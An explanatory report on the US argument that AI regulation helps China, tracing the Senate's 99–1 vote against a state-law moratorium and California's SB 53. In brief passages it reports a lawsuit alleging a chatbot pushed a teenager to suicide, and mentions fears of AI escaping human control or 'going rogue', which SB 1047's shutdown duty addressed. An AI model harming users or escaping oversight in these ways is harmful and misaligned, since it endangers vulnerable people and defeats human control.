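# AI safety measures that passed despite the argument that regulation helps China

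## The argument that AI rules help China, and what counts as defeating it

Most new artificial intelligence (AI) law in the United States has come from the states. As of June 2025, no broad federal law governed the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Opponents of state and federal AI laws often raise the race objection, which is that rules at home would slow American developers and let China take the lead. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), an overview of the debate for Washington Post readers, presents it first, as the main argument against regulation.

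Some measures have passed or survived despite the argument that regulation helps China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and members of Congress have pressed for tighter limits on AI chip sales to China. Whether the argument lost in these cases depends on what it claims and what counts as losing.

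### Three premises and a conclusion

Spelled out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. The proposed rule would slow American AI developers.
2. Chinese developers would bear no equal burden.
3. Losing the lead to China would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

Therefore lawmakers should reject the rule.

Politicians rarely state the whole argument, and the parts they omit matter. The first two premises establish only that the gap between the two countries would shrink. Suppose American developers are L months ahead, and a rule delays them by a months and Chinese developers by c months. China takes the lead only if a − c is greater than L. A reporting duty that delays a company by two weeks cannot by itself reverse a six-month lead, though many such duties together might, which may be why objectors talk about a thousand state bills much more often than about a single bill.

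The third premise compares two harms. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described the first in a September 2025 article, posted on the committee's site as *Will AI's Future be American?*. He wrote that if China wins, the world risks an order in which "freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion." That describes how bad the loss would be, but the comparison also requires an estimate of how much a particular rule would raise the chance of that loss, and objectors seldom offer one.

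The third premise also depends on how much harm the rule would prevent. Phillips treats the claim that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown as a separate argument against regulation, and reports that President Donald Trump has called such fears a "hoax". But the claim also supports the race objection, because anyone who believes it will find the third premise easy to accept. The premise is much harder to accept for someone who thinks advanced AI could escape human control, since such a disaster would reach Americans whichever country's developer caused it.

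### Patchwork, compliance cost and one-sided restraint

In 2025, the most common version of the argument was about the number of different state AI laws, which opponents call a patchwork. Bradley (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned on 30 June of "a conflicting patchwork of laws that will undermine America's global leadership". Trump used the same word in an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order complains that 50 regulatory regimes are hardest on start-ups, and says the country is in "a race with adversaries for supremacy". Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) opposes the argument but summarizes it fairly: differing laws make compliance difficult, which slows the innovation needed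 to beat China.

This version relies on the first premise, and specifically on delay caused by differences among the rules. It is therefore compatible with a single strict federal law, and it weakens each time one state copies another's statute instead of writing its own.

Complaints about compliance costs are broader, because they apply to a single law as well as to fifty. In its 13 March 2025 proposals for the federal government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) asked the government to neutralise any "PRC [People's Republic of China] benefit from American AI companies having to comply" with overly burdensome state laws. This request combines the first two premises, that the law imposes costs on American companies and that their Chinese rivals gain by avoiding them. That August, OpenAI (2025) made the second premise explicit in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, arguing that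 Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws. A state can write its law to cover any developer that offers a model to its residents, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country. However, China has AI rules of its own, so a Chinese developer that ignores California's law still faces regulation at home.

A third version of the argument concerns restraint by one side alone. On 15 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any halt to AI development, telling reporters that "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Johnson called the halt a "moratorium". From here on, this report uses that word only as it was used in the 2025 debates, to mean a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed number of years.

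A halt slows developers by definition, so Johnson's argument depends on the second premise, that China would carry on. An agreement binding both countries would remove that premise. Phillips reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking for government help with "international coordination" that same month. Johnson expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI when they met. Johnson also said that companies could slow down voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with his objection, since a voluntary slowdown by American companies would give up the same ground to China.

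### State law, federal law and preemption

Congress and the states can both make laws on AI, and federal law prevails where they conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) traces this rule to the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution and classifies the ways federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Preemption is express when the federal law states it and implied when it follows from the law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption can occur when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects specified kinds of state law from preemption.

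According to the same primer, supporters of preemption in other industries cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents cite local experimentation and accountability to voters. The argument that AI rules help China adds concern about a foreign adversary to this older debate.

Only federal law can override state law, and a president cannot make federal law alone. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) writes that Trump's December order did not and could not cancel any state law. It directed officials to challenge state laws in court, look for grants they could withhold and draft a bill for Congress. Courts can also strike down state laws that burden trade between states. Bullock doubts that such a challenge would succeed against the best-known frontier AI laws, because the Supreme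 Court held in 2023 that these challenges generally fail unless the state has discriminated against out-of-state businesses.

What would replace the state laws is a separate question. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. A national standard could be a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. Congress could also override state laws without replacing them. Bullock observes that advocates of preemption now speak of a "federal framework" because the public likes the idea of federal AI policy considerably more than the idea of stopping states from regulating it.

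### Bills that pass anyway

Most federal bills fail, and Bullock considers this by far the most likely outcome even for an AI bill that the President supports. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 41 of the 100 senators can block it. Sponsors therefore look for a bill that will pass anyway and attach their measure to it.

One such vehicle is a budget reconciliation bill, which changes spending and taxes. It can pass the Senate with a simple majority, as the legal publication Lawfare explains, but it must satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions unrelated to the budget. Under the tests in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. A senator has to object to specific text for the rule to be enforced. If the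 presiding officer agrees, that text is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill proceeds. Anyone who wants to put AI policy into a budget bill therefore has to tie it to federal money.

No such rule applies to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. Congress passed it in December 2025 for the 65th year in a row, with a Senate vote of 77–20, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate sends annual defense bill to Trump's desk before Christmas* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that many policymakers see this record as a reason to use the bill for other policies. Sponsors can put a measure into a manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that passes without a separate vote on each. House and Senate negotiators can remove it just as quietly if it threatens the larger bill.

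This makes votes on the final bill poor evidence about the race objection. The 2025 defence bill contained a 3.8% pay rise for troops, and a member who voted for that also had to vote for everything else in the bill. A majority may have supported a provision that negotiators dropped. A separate vote on whether to add or remove one provision is far more informative.

### Why the laws count operations and dollars

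Frontier AI laws leave out most companies that build or use AI, largely through thresholds for training compute and revenue.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would thus need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations. This measure appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. More compute has also generally meant a more capable model, but the relationship is loose and weakens over time. As training methods improve, a new model below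 the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

A revenue threshold separates developers by their ability to pay for compliance. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In its August letter, OpenAI gave the usual reason for exempting small developers, that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot. A revenue threshold alone would cover large companies outside the AI industry, such as supermarket chains, and a compute threshold alone might cover a start-up that had rented chips for one very large training run.

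The thresholds exempt small developers, which removes part of the race objection's first premise. The exemption largely answers the emphasis in Trump's order on the burden on start-ups, and Cruz's warning of a patchwork that only large technology companies could navigate. It doesn't answer the claim that the rule will slow the biggest developers, which are the ones competing with China at the frontier.

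### Which measures count, and how far each one went

A measure can pass without defeating the race objection if nobody with power over the outcome raised it. This report therefore includes a measure only if people with that power, such as legislators, a governor, the President or administration officials, are on record making the objection to it. Companies and super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) often make the argument more forcefully. Andrews reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC, said an earlier version of New York's bill would "open the door for China to win". Such statements are good evidence of pressure on lawmakers but weaker evidence of what the lawmakers believed.

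The outcomes also differ greatly in weight.

| Outcome | What changes | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature's bill becomes law | Companies or agencies have new legal duties | A later law, a court or, for a state law, federal preemption |
| The executive acts | Officials use powers they already have, sometimes to make demands of companies | The same president, the next one or a court |
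| Legislators defeat a deregulatory proposal | Nothing new; existing rules stay, as does the power to make more | Another attempt in a later bill |
| A committee or one chamber passes a bill | Nothing in law, though members' support is on record | The end of the legislative session |
| A company makes a voluntary promise | The company's own conduct | The company's change of mind |

The order runs only roughly from more binding to less. A promise a company keeps may do more for safety than a bill that stalls after passing one chamber. Any federal bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

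### Four ways for the objection to fail

Supporters of a measure may refute the objection by attacking one of its premises. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, denies that lighter oversight is the way to beat China. Others attack the second premise by pointing to China's own rules. A case belongs under this heading only if the people who decided it used the rebuttal themselves, so even a sound rebuttal from a campaigner does not qualify if no legislator repeated it.

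A majority can also pass a rule without answering the argument. Members may care more about protecting children, or about their state's right to govern itself, than about the race with China. Some may even accept all three premises in general and still vote for the specific rule. The argument then remains unrefuted, and opponents can use it just as forcefully against the next rule.

Sponsors often avoid the objection by narrowing the measure. They raise a threshold, cut a fine or drop a duty until opponents relent or have little left to oppose. The objection has then partly succeeded, and comparing the first draft with the final text gives an idea of how much, provided that other complaints did not force the same changes.

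Finally, supporters can turn the objection into a reason for the measure by agreeing that the United States must stay ahead and arguing that the rule will help. Heritage uses this argument as well as the refutation. It argues that China will win if nobody uses American technology, and that people need standards before they will trust AI enough to adopt it. Supporters of export controls on AI chips, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, can argue the same way because the controls are meant to slow Chinese developers.

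One measure may show several of these at once, and the evidence for each is different. A vote count shows that the objection lost, but not why. Floor speeches, veto messages and signing statements give reasons, though politicians choose them with an audience in mind. Changes to a bill's text are harder to misrepresent, but they show only what the sponsors conceded.

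## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a freeze on state AI laws, July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The margin probably understates the influence of the argument that regulation helps China, which the moratorium's supporters had pressed for weeks. On the morning of 30 June, people on both sides expected the moratorium to survive. It fell because a handful of Republican senators put child safety, performers' rights and the powers of their own states ahead of the contest with China.

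### From a think tank's idea to the House bill

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Cruz took up the idea a year later. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in early May 2025, he said he planned a "regulatory sandbox for AI" that would keep states from over-regulating the industry, according to Gross's *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (2025). Sam Altman told Cruz that month that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

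House Republicans wrote a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The House passed the bill in May by a single vote.

Congress had overridden state laws before, but usually to replace them with a national rule. Obsolete cites food labelling in 1990 and trucking in 1994 as examples. The moratorium came with no national rule, and some of its supporters had recognized this problem. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted it in the House, had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

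Some House members had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June that she had missed the provision in the 940-page bill and would have voted no had she seen it, Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. She threatened to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it.

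### Tying the moratorium to broadband money

A plain ban on state laws was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule in the Senate, so Cruz's committee released a new version on 5 June that made the ban a condition of funding. It added $500 million to a federal programme that pays for internet connections in poorly served areas, and states that wanted the support would have to stop regulating AI.

The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its procedures, ruled on 21 June that this version satisfied the Byrd rule. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him. The parliamentarian reopened the question five days later, because the text might have let the Commerce Department withhold the $42.5 billion already in the programme from states that had taken none of the new $500 million.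 Cruz's side clarified that a state would risk its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new money, and the parliamentarian approved the provision again.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, disputed that the choice was now voluntary. She argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state took the new money. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the link to broadband backfired on Cruz because opponents could now warn rural states about their internet grants as well as their AI laws.

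The funding condition also made the moratorium a weaker answer to the argument that regulation helps China. Obsolete calculated that Montana's broadband allocation equalled 22% of its state budget, and New York's 0.3%. A state with few AI laws and many unconnected homes would therefore have been under strong pressure to comply, while New York could have refused the money and kept regulating. If Cantwell was wrong about Lutnick's powers, the final version would have left the states most likely to burden frontier developers free to do so.

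### How supporters used the race with China

Cruz put China at the centre of his case. His committee's fact sheet on the provision was titled "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race". On 28 June he told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that a Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He said China would dominate the world economy for a generation if the United States lost the race.

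Cruz cited the early internet as evidence, arguing that the United States regulated it lightly in the 1990s while Europe regulated it heavily, and that American companies pulled ahead. The comparison supports the premise that rules slow developers, although American companies also had a larger single market and more venture capital. It does not support the premise that Chinese developers would face a lighter regulatory burden.

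House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in early June that 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" would have national security implications. According to StateScoop, Lutnick wrote that a single standard was necessary to stay ahead of America's adversaries and would let companies build technology for the military without interference. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed the moratorium, and describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

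American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, paid for a seven-figure advertising campaign. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the country was "in a race with China" and that a state-by-state system would slow it down. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said China was pursuing a coordinated national strategy to dominate AI while American companies faced conflicting state rules.

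Many business groups emphasized China less than Cruz did. His committee published excerpts from eleven statements of support under the title *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision*. Only one, from a start-up lobby, the American Innovators Network, mentions China. Five more mention American leadership or competitiveness in general terms. The other five, including the US Chamber of Commerce's, give reasons unrelated to China, such as the cost of a patchwork of state laws, the need for consistent rules or the merits of the bill.

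### Who opposed it, and why

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to the freeze because it would limit their states' powers. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, they wrote that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but could not support a provision that stopped states from protecting their citizens. They opposed the freeze even though they shared the goal behind the argument that regulation helps China.

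Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, called the proposal "irresponsible" and said it would destroy reasonable efforts to prevent known harms. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, wrote separately that he recognized the risks of competition from China and of over-regulation. But he objected that the moratorium's definitions were so broad that they endangered existing Tennessee laws and the state's ability to deal with unforeseen problems.

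More than 260 legislators from all 50 states also signed a letter warning that the moratorium would remove protections against harms ranging from deepfake scams to discrimination by algorithms. Texas had just passed AI legislation that included protections for children, and its legislature meets only every other year. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that if Congress had overridden that legislation, legislators would have had to wait two years to respond.

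Child-safety groups argued that Congress was taking away the only protection available. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the moratorium would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return at the federal level". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, wrote to lawmakers with other bereaved parents. She is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, and she described the moratorium as a licence to market dangerous products with no accountability.

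Musicians wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had campaigned for the act, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made it one of her main reasons for opposing the moratorium. The Writers Guild of America East also urged people to call their senators on the day of the vote, in a statement that Cantwell's office included in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

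The same collection shows that the provision affected many other interests. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, with more than 40,000 members, objected that states could no longer protect workers from automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried about rules on robocalls and self-driving cars. The Markup also lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights organization NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as opponents.

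Populist conservatives opposed the moratorium because they distrusted large technology companies. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called it "AI amnesty" for companies he accused of stealing copyrighted work, harming children and silencing conservatives. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, gave Davis hours of airtime on his podcast. The Heritage Foundation also opposed the moratorium. Its analyst Daniel Cochrane said all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so", according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

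These groups would have struggled to agree on a federal AI law, but they only had to oppose the freeze. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed in *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that it is easy to agree on what one does not want.

### The five-year compromise and its collapse

Blackburn was the Republican Cruz most needed to win over. On 25 June she wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to oppose the provision, and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly also signed the letter. But she had herself proposed a two-year pause on state laws, which Cruz dismissed.

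On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year freeze, with exemptions for the kinds of law Blackburn cared about. She accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico.

The operative wording, which Cantwell's office quoted in *Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids and Consumers*, exempted a state law if it passed two tests. The law had to be "generally applicable", meaning that it did not single out AI, and it had to deal with AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden". The clause listed laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness as examples of generally applicable laws.

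Both tests threatened laws that the deal was supposed to save. Some states have restricted automatic dialling machines for decades, and Cantwell argued that these laws were not generally applicable because they treat a machine differently from a human caller. A coalition of more than 130 organizations raised a similar problem with the burden test. Legislators had written many recent child-safety laws in response to algorithms and AI, so those laws "burden AI systems by design". A company could have challenged almost any of them in court, and the coalition said the state would then have had to prove that the burden was not excessive.

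The research group LawAI published an analysis on Sunday night that reached much the same conclusion, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. Davis and Bannon spent that day urging listeners to call their senators. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. He also lobbied the White House to stay silent.

At about eight in the evening, Blackburn announced that she was withdrawing her support for the agreed text, which she said could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment with a single instruction, "Strike section 40012".

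Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon says he spoke to her on Monday and promised his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, and Van Beek agreed that events had gone much as Bannon and Davis described. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. Her public explanation is closer to the legal criticism than to Bannon's, but both reached her on the same day and reinforced each other. The legal analysis gave her a reason to withdraw, and the podcast campaign showed that conservative voters would approve.

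### How much catastrophic risk mattered

AI safety advocates did much of the campaign's work. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with building the coalition, and says Blackburn probably would not have changed course without them. But in public they relied heavily on other groups' concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation told members of Congress that the moratorium threatened states' rights and consumer protection. When the compromise appeared, the group warned that the ELVIS Act would not survive it.

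Some opponents of the freeze did warn of catastrophe from advanced AI. The Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements for viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax that recalled warnings by conservative politicians, including Cruz, about AI surpassing humans and "going rogue". Greene wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films. She also pointed out that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which is a reason to keep state powers whether or not one expects a catastrophe.

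The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded just after the vote, in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, that almost no one had voiced worries about catastrophic risk, though he presumed these worries had influence in the background. Transformer went further and guessed that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, would have passed.

Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence for that guess. The compromise was meant to protect children and performers, and did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. She accepted those terms, and withdrew her support when critics persuaded her that the compromise failed to protect children and performers. Hawley and Paul never accepted it, and they might have opposed a narrower moratorium too. But Cruz could lose both of their votes and still win if he kept Blackburn's, so her priorities mattered more than theirs.

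### What 99–1 measures

Senators voted at around four in the morning, during an all-night session on amendments to the budget bill, and by then everyone knew the result. Their positions on the evening of 30 June are a better guide to how the Senate was divided.

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. The amendment to remove the moratorium needed a majority. A tie would have defeated it unless Vice President JD Vance had voted against the moratorium, which the White House had backed. The table adds up the likely votes for the amendment, assuming every Democrat opposed the moratorium.

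| Senators voting to remove the moratorium | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 47 Democrats, Hawley and Paul | 49 | It stays |
| Adding Blackburn | 50 | It stays, on a tie |
| Adding Susan Collins of Maine, who joined Blackburn's amendment | 51 | It goes |
| Adding Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, an early opponent | 52 | It goes |
| Adding Kevin Cramer, Rick Scott and John Cornyn, who had voiced concerns | 55 | It goes |

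In Nguyen's account, the Senate was deadlocked at 50–50 until Collins joined the freeze's opponents. That count omits Ron Johnson, whom the Texas Tribune had named among the most ardent Republican opponents a few days earlier. Including him makes the split about 52–48. The three senators who had only voiced concerns might well have stayed with their party, particularly if Trump had asked them to, so the opponents probably had at most 55 votes.

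The table also casts doubt on Cruz's claim that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Without her, the amendment to remove the moratorium would have had 50 votes, counting Ron Johnson but not Collins, and would have needed only one more Republican to pass. Collins declared her support only after Blackburn had changed sides, and nobody can know whether she would have done so otherwise.

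The other Republicans changed their votes for reasons that had little to do with AI. Supporters had hoped that Trump would endorse the moratorium overnight, but he did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, wrote that party leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite Republicans before the vote on the whole bill, and to signal that the total did not reflect senators' real positions. Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but the leaders did need unity, since the budget bill passed later that day by 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie.

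Even the one vote against the amendment is poor evidence of support for the moratorium. Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who cast it, opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced that he would not seek re-election. Mowshowitz says Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle.

### What happened to the argument about China

Even in defeat, Cruz kept arguing that state AI laws would help China. On the Senate floor he said that those who "hated the moratorium" included China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien point out that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had fought it. Even if the Chinese government did hate the moratorium, that would not show that state laws help Chinese developers. Cruz and 51 other Republican senators voted against the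 moratorium, and by the test he had set on 28 June, that vote was a gift to China.

The moratorium's opponents did not refute the argument that regulation helps China. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, and that the states had passed them. This answered the demand for a single national standard, since none existed, but not the claim about China. Cantwell came closer to reversing the argument when she said that removing the moratorium would let Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI", but she did not explain how. Many of the senators who voted against the moratorium shared the aim of keeping the US ahead of China.

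Opponents of the freeze won without having to make concessions. Cruz changed the moratorium from a ban on every state to a condition of funding, shortened it from ten years to five, and added exemptions, but he still lost. Existing state laws stayed in force. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimates that the moratorium would also have halted more than 1,000 bills pending in state legislatures.

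Even if the Senate had kept the moratorium, the House would still have had to approve the amended bill. The House passed the bill without it on 3 July by 218–214, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. If the moratorium had stayed in and only Greene had carried out her threat, the bill would have passed by 217–215. If a second Republican had also changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the bill would have failed. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, had also spoken against the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, and Republicans tried again before the end of the year.

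## California's SB 53, after the veto of SB 1047

The Senate vote left states free to write new AI laws, and California did so within three months. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Wiener gave up a lot between the two bills, but most of his concessions addressed complaints about cost and California's economy, not about China.

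### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill also covered modified versions of those models if the changes cost at least $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The shutdown duty also applied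 only to models under the developer's direct control, not to copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

Wiener had already softened the bill by then. GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that he accepted several changes proposed by Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer. He dropped a planned agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and removed perjury charges for developers who wrongly certified a model as safe.

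### Competitiveness weighed more than China

The technology industry complained mostly about cost and legal uncertainty. In a joint letter, the trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". Their foreign example was Europe, which they said had held back its technology sector with bad policy, and they did not mention China. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the trade associations SIIA and CTA, came closer to the race objection, saying the bill would weaken national security as well as innovation and the state's economy.

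OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its letter to Wiener, to support its main argument that the federal government rather than California should regulate frontier models. It said that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with risks such as biological weapons, and that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". OpenAI also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

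Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto a state bill. In their letter of 15 August 2024, quoted by GovTech, they warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also urged a veto to protect innovation, according to Fortune (2024).

Four days later, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), sent a longer letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, though as members of Congress they had no vote on the bill. They argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on barely existed. They also feared that developers would move to another jurisdiction or would stop releasing models openly, which would hurt small companies. Near the end they briefly raised the race objection, saying that the United States led China in AI, that this lead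 was "by no means guaranteed", and that lawmakers should take great care not to damage American innovation.

The objection that regulation hurts competitiveness in general clearly carried more weight than the argument about China, and much of it concerned competition between American states. California loses jobs and tax revenue if a company moves from San Francisco to Austin, but the company's models are still American. The move would help China only if it also slowed the company down.

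Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computation instead of the danger they posed. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, even when nobody was using the model in a high-risk setting. He worried about curtailing innovation and pointed out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act, provided that it rested on evidence.

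### From the expert report to the final votes

To get that evidence, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government would have ways to check.

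Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. It included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both of which Lofgren and Eshoo had said they would support. The state Senate passed that version on 28 May. On 9 July Wiener drew on the expert report to add transparency duties for the largest developers, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

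On 12 August OpenAI sent Newsom a letter making the argument that regulation helps China. OpenAI's public summary of the letter does not name SB 53. The company asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed either a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had signed both. It also warned against an AI version of California's 1970 environmental law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

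Sponsors weakened SB 53 after the industry lobbied against it, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The late changes, listed in an analysis for the California State Assembly, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors, though employees kept them. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm, and no longer required developers to publish their risk assessments of models used inside the company. An earlier version had required outside audits of some systems, but the final one did not, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

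The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. Winshell gives the vote as 57–7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favour, probably because members can add their votes after the roll call. The Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

Newsom presented the law as good for the industry. His announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), repeats the figure of 32 companies out of 50 and has a section on California's "AI dominance", but does not mention China. Cuéllar, Li and Chayes came closest, saying in a joint statement that AI policy should keep "America at the forefront of technology". Newsom also called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing message, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB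 53*.

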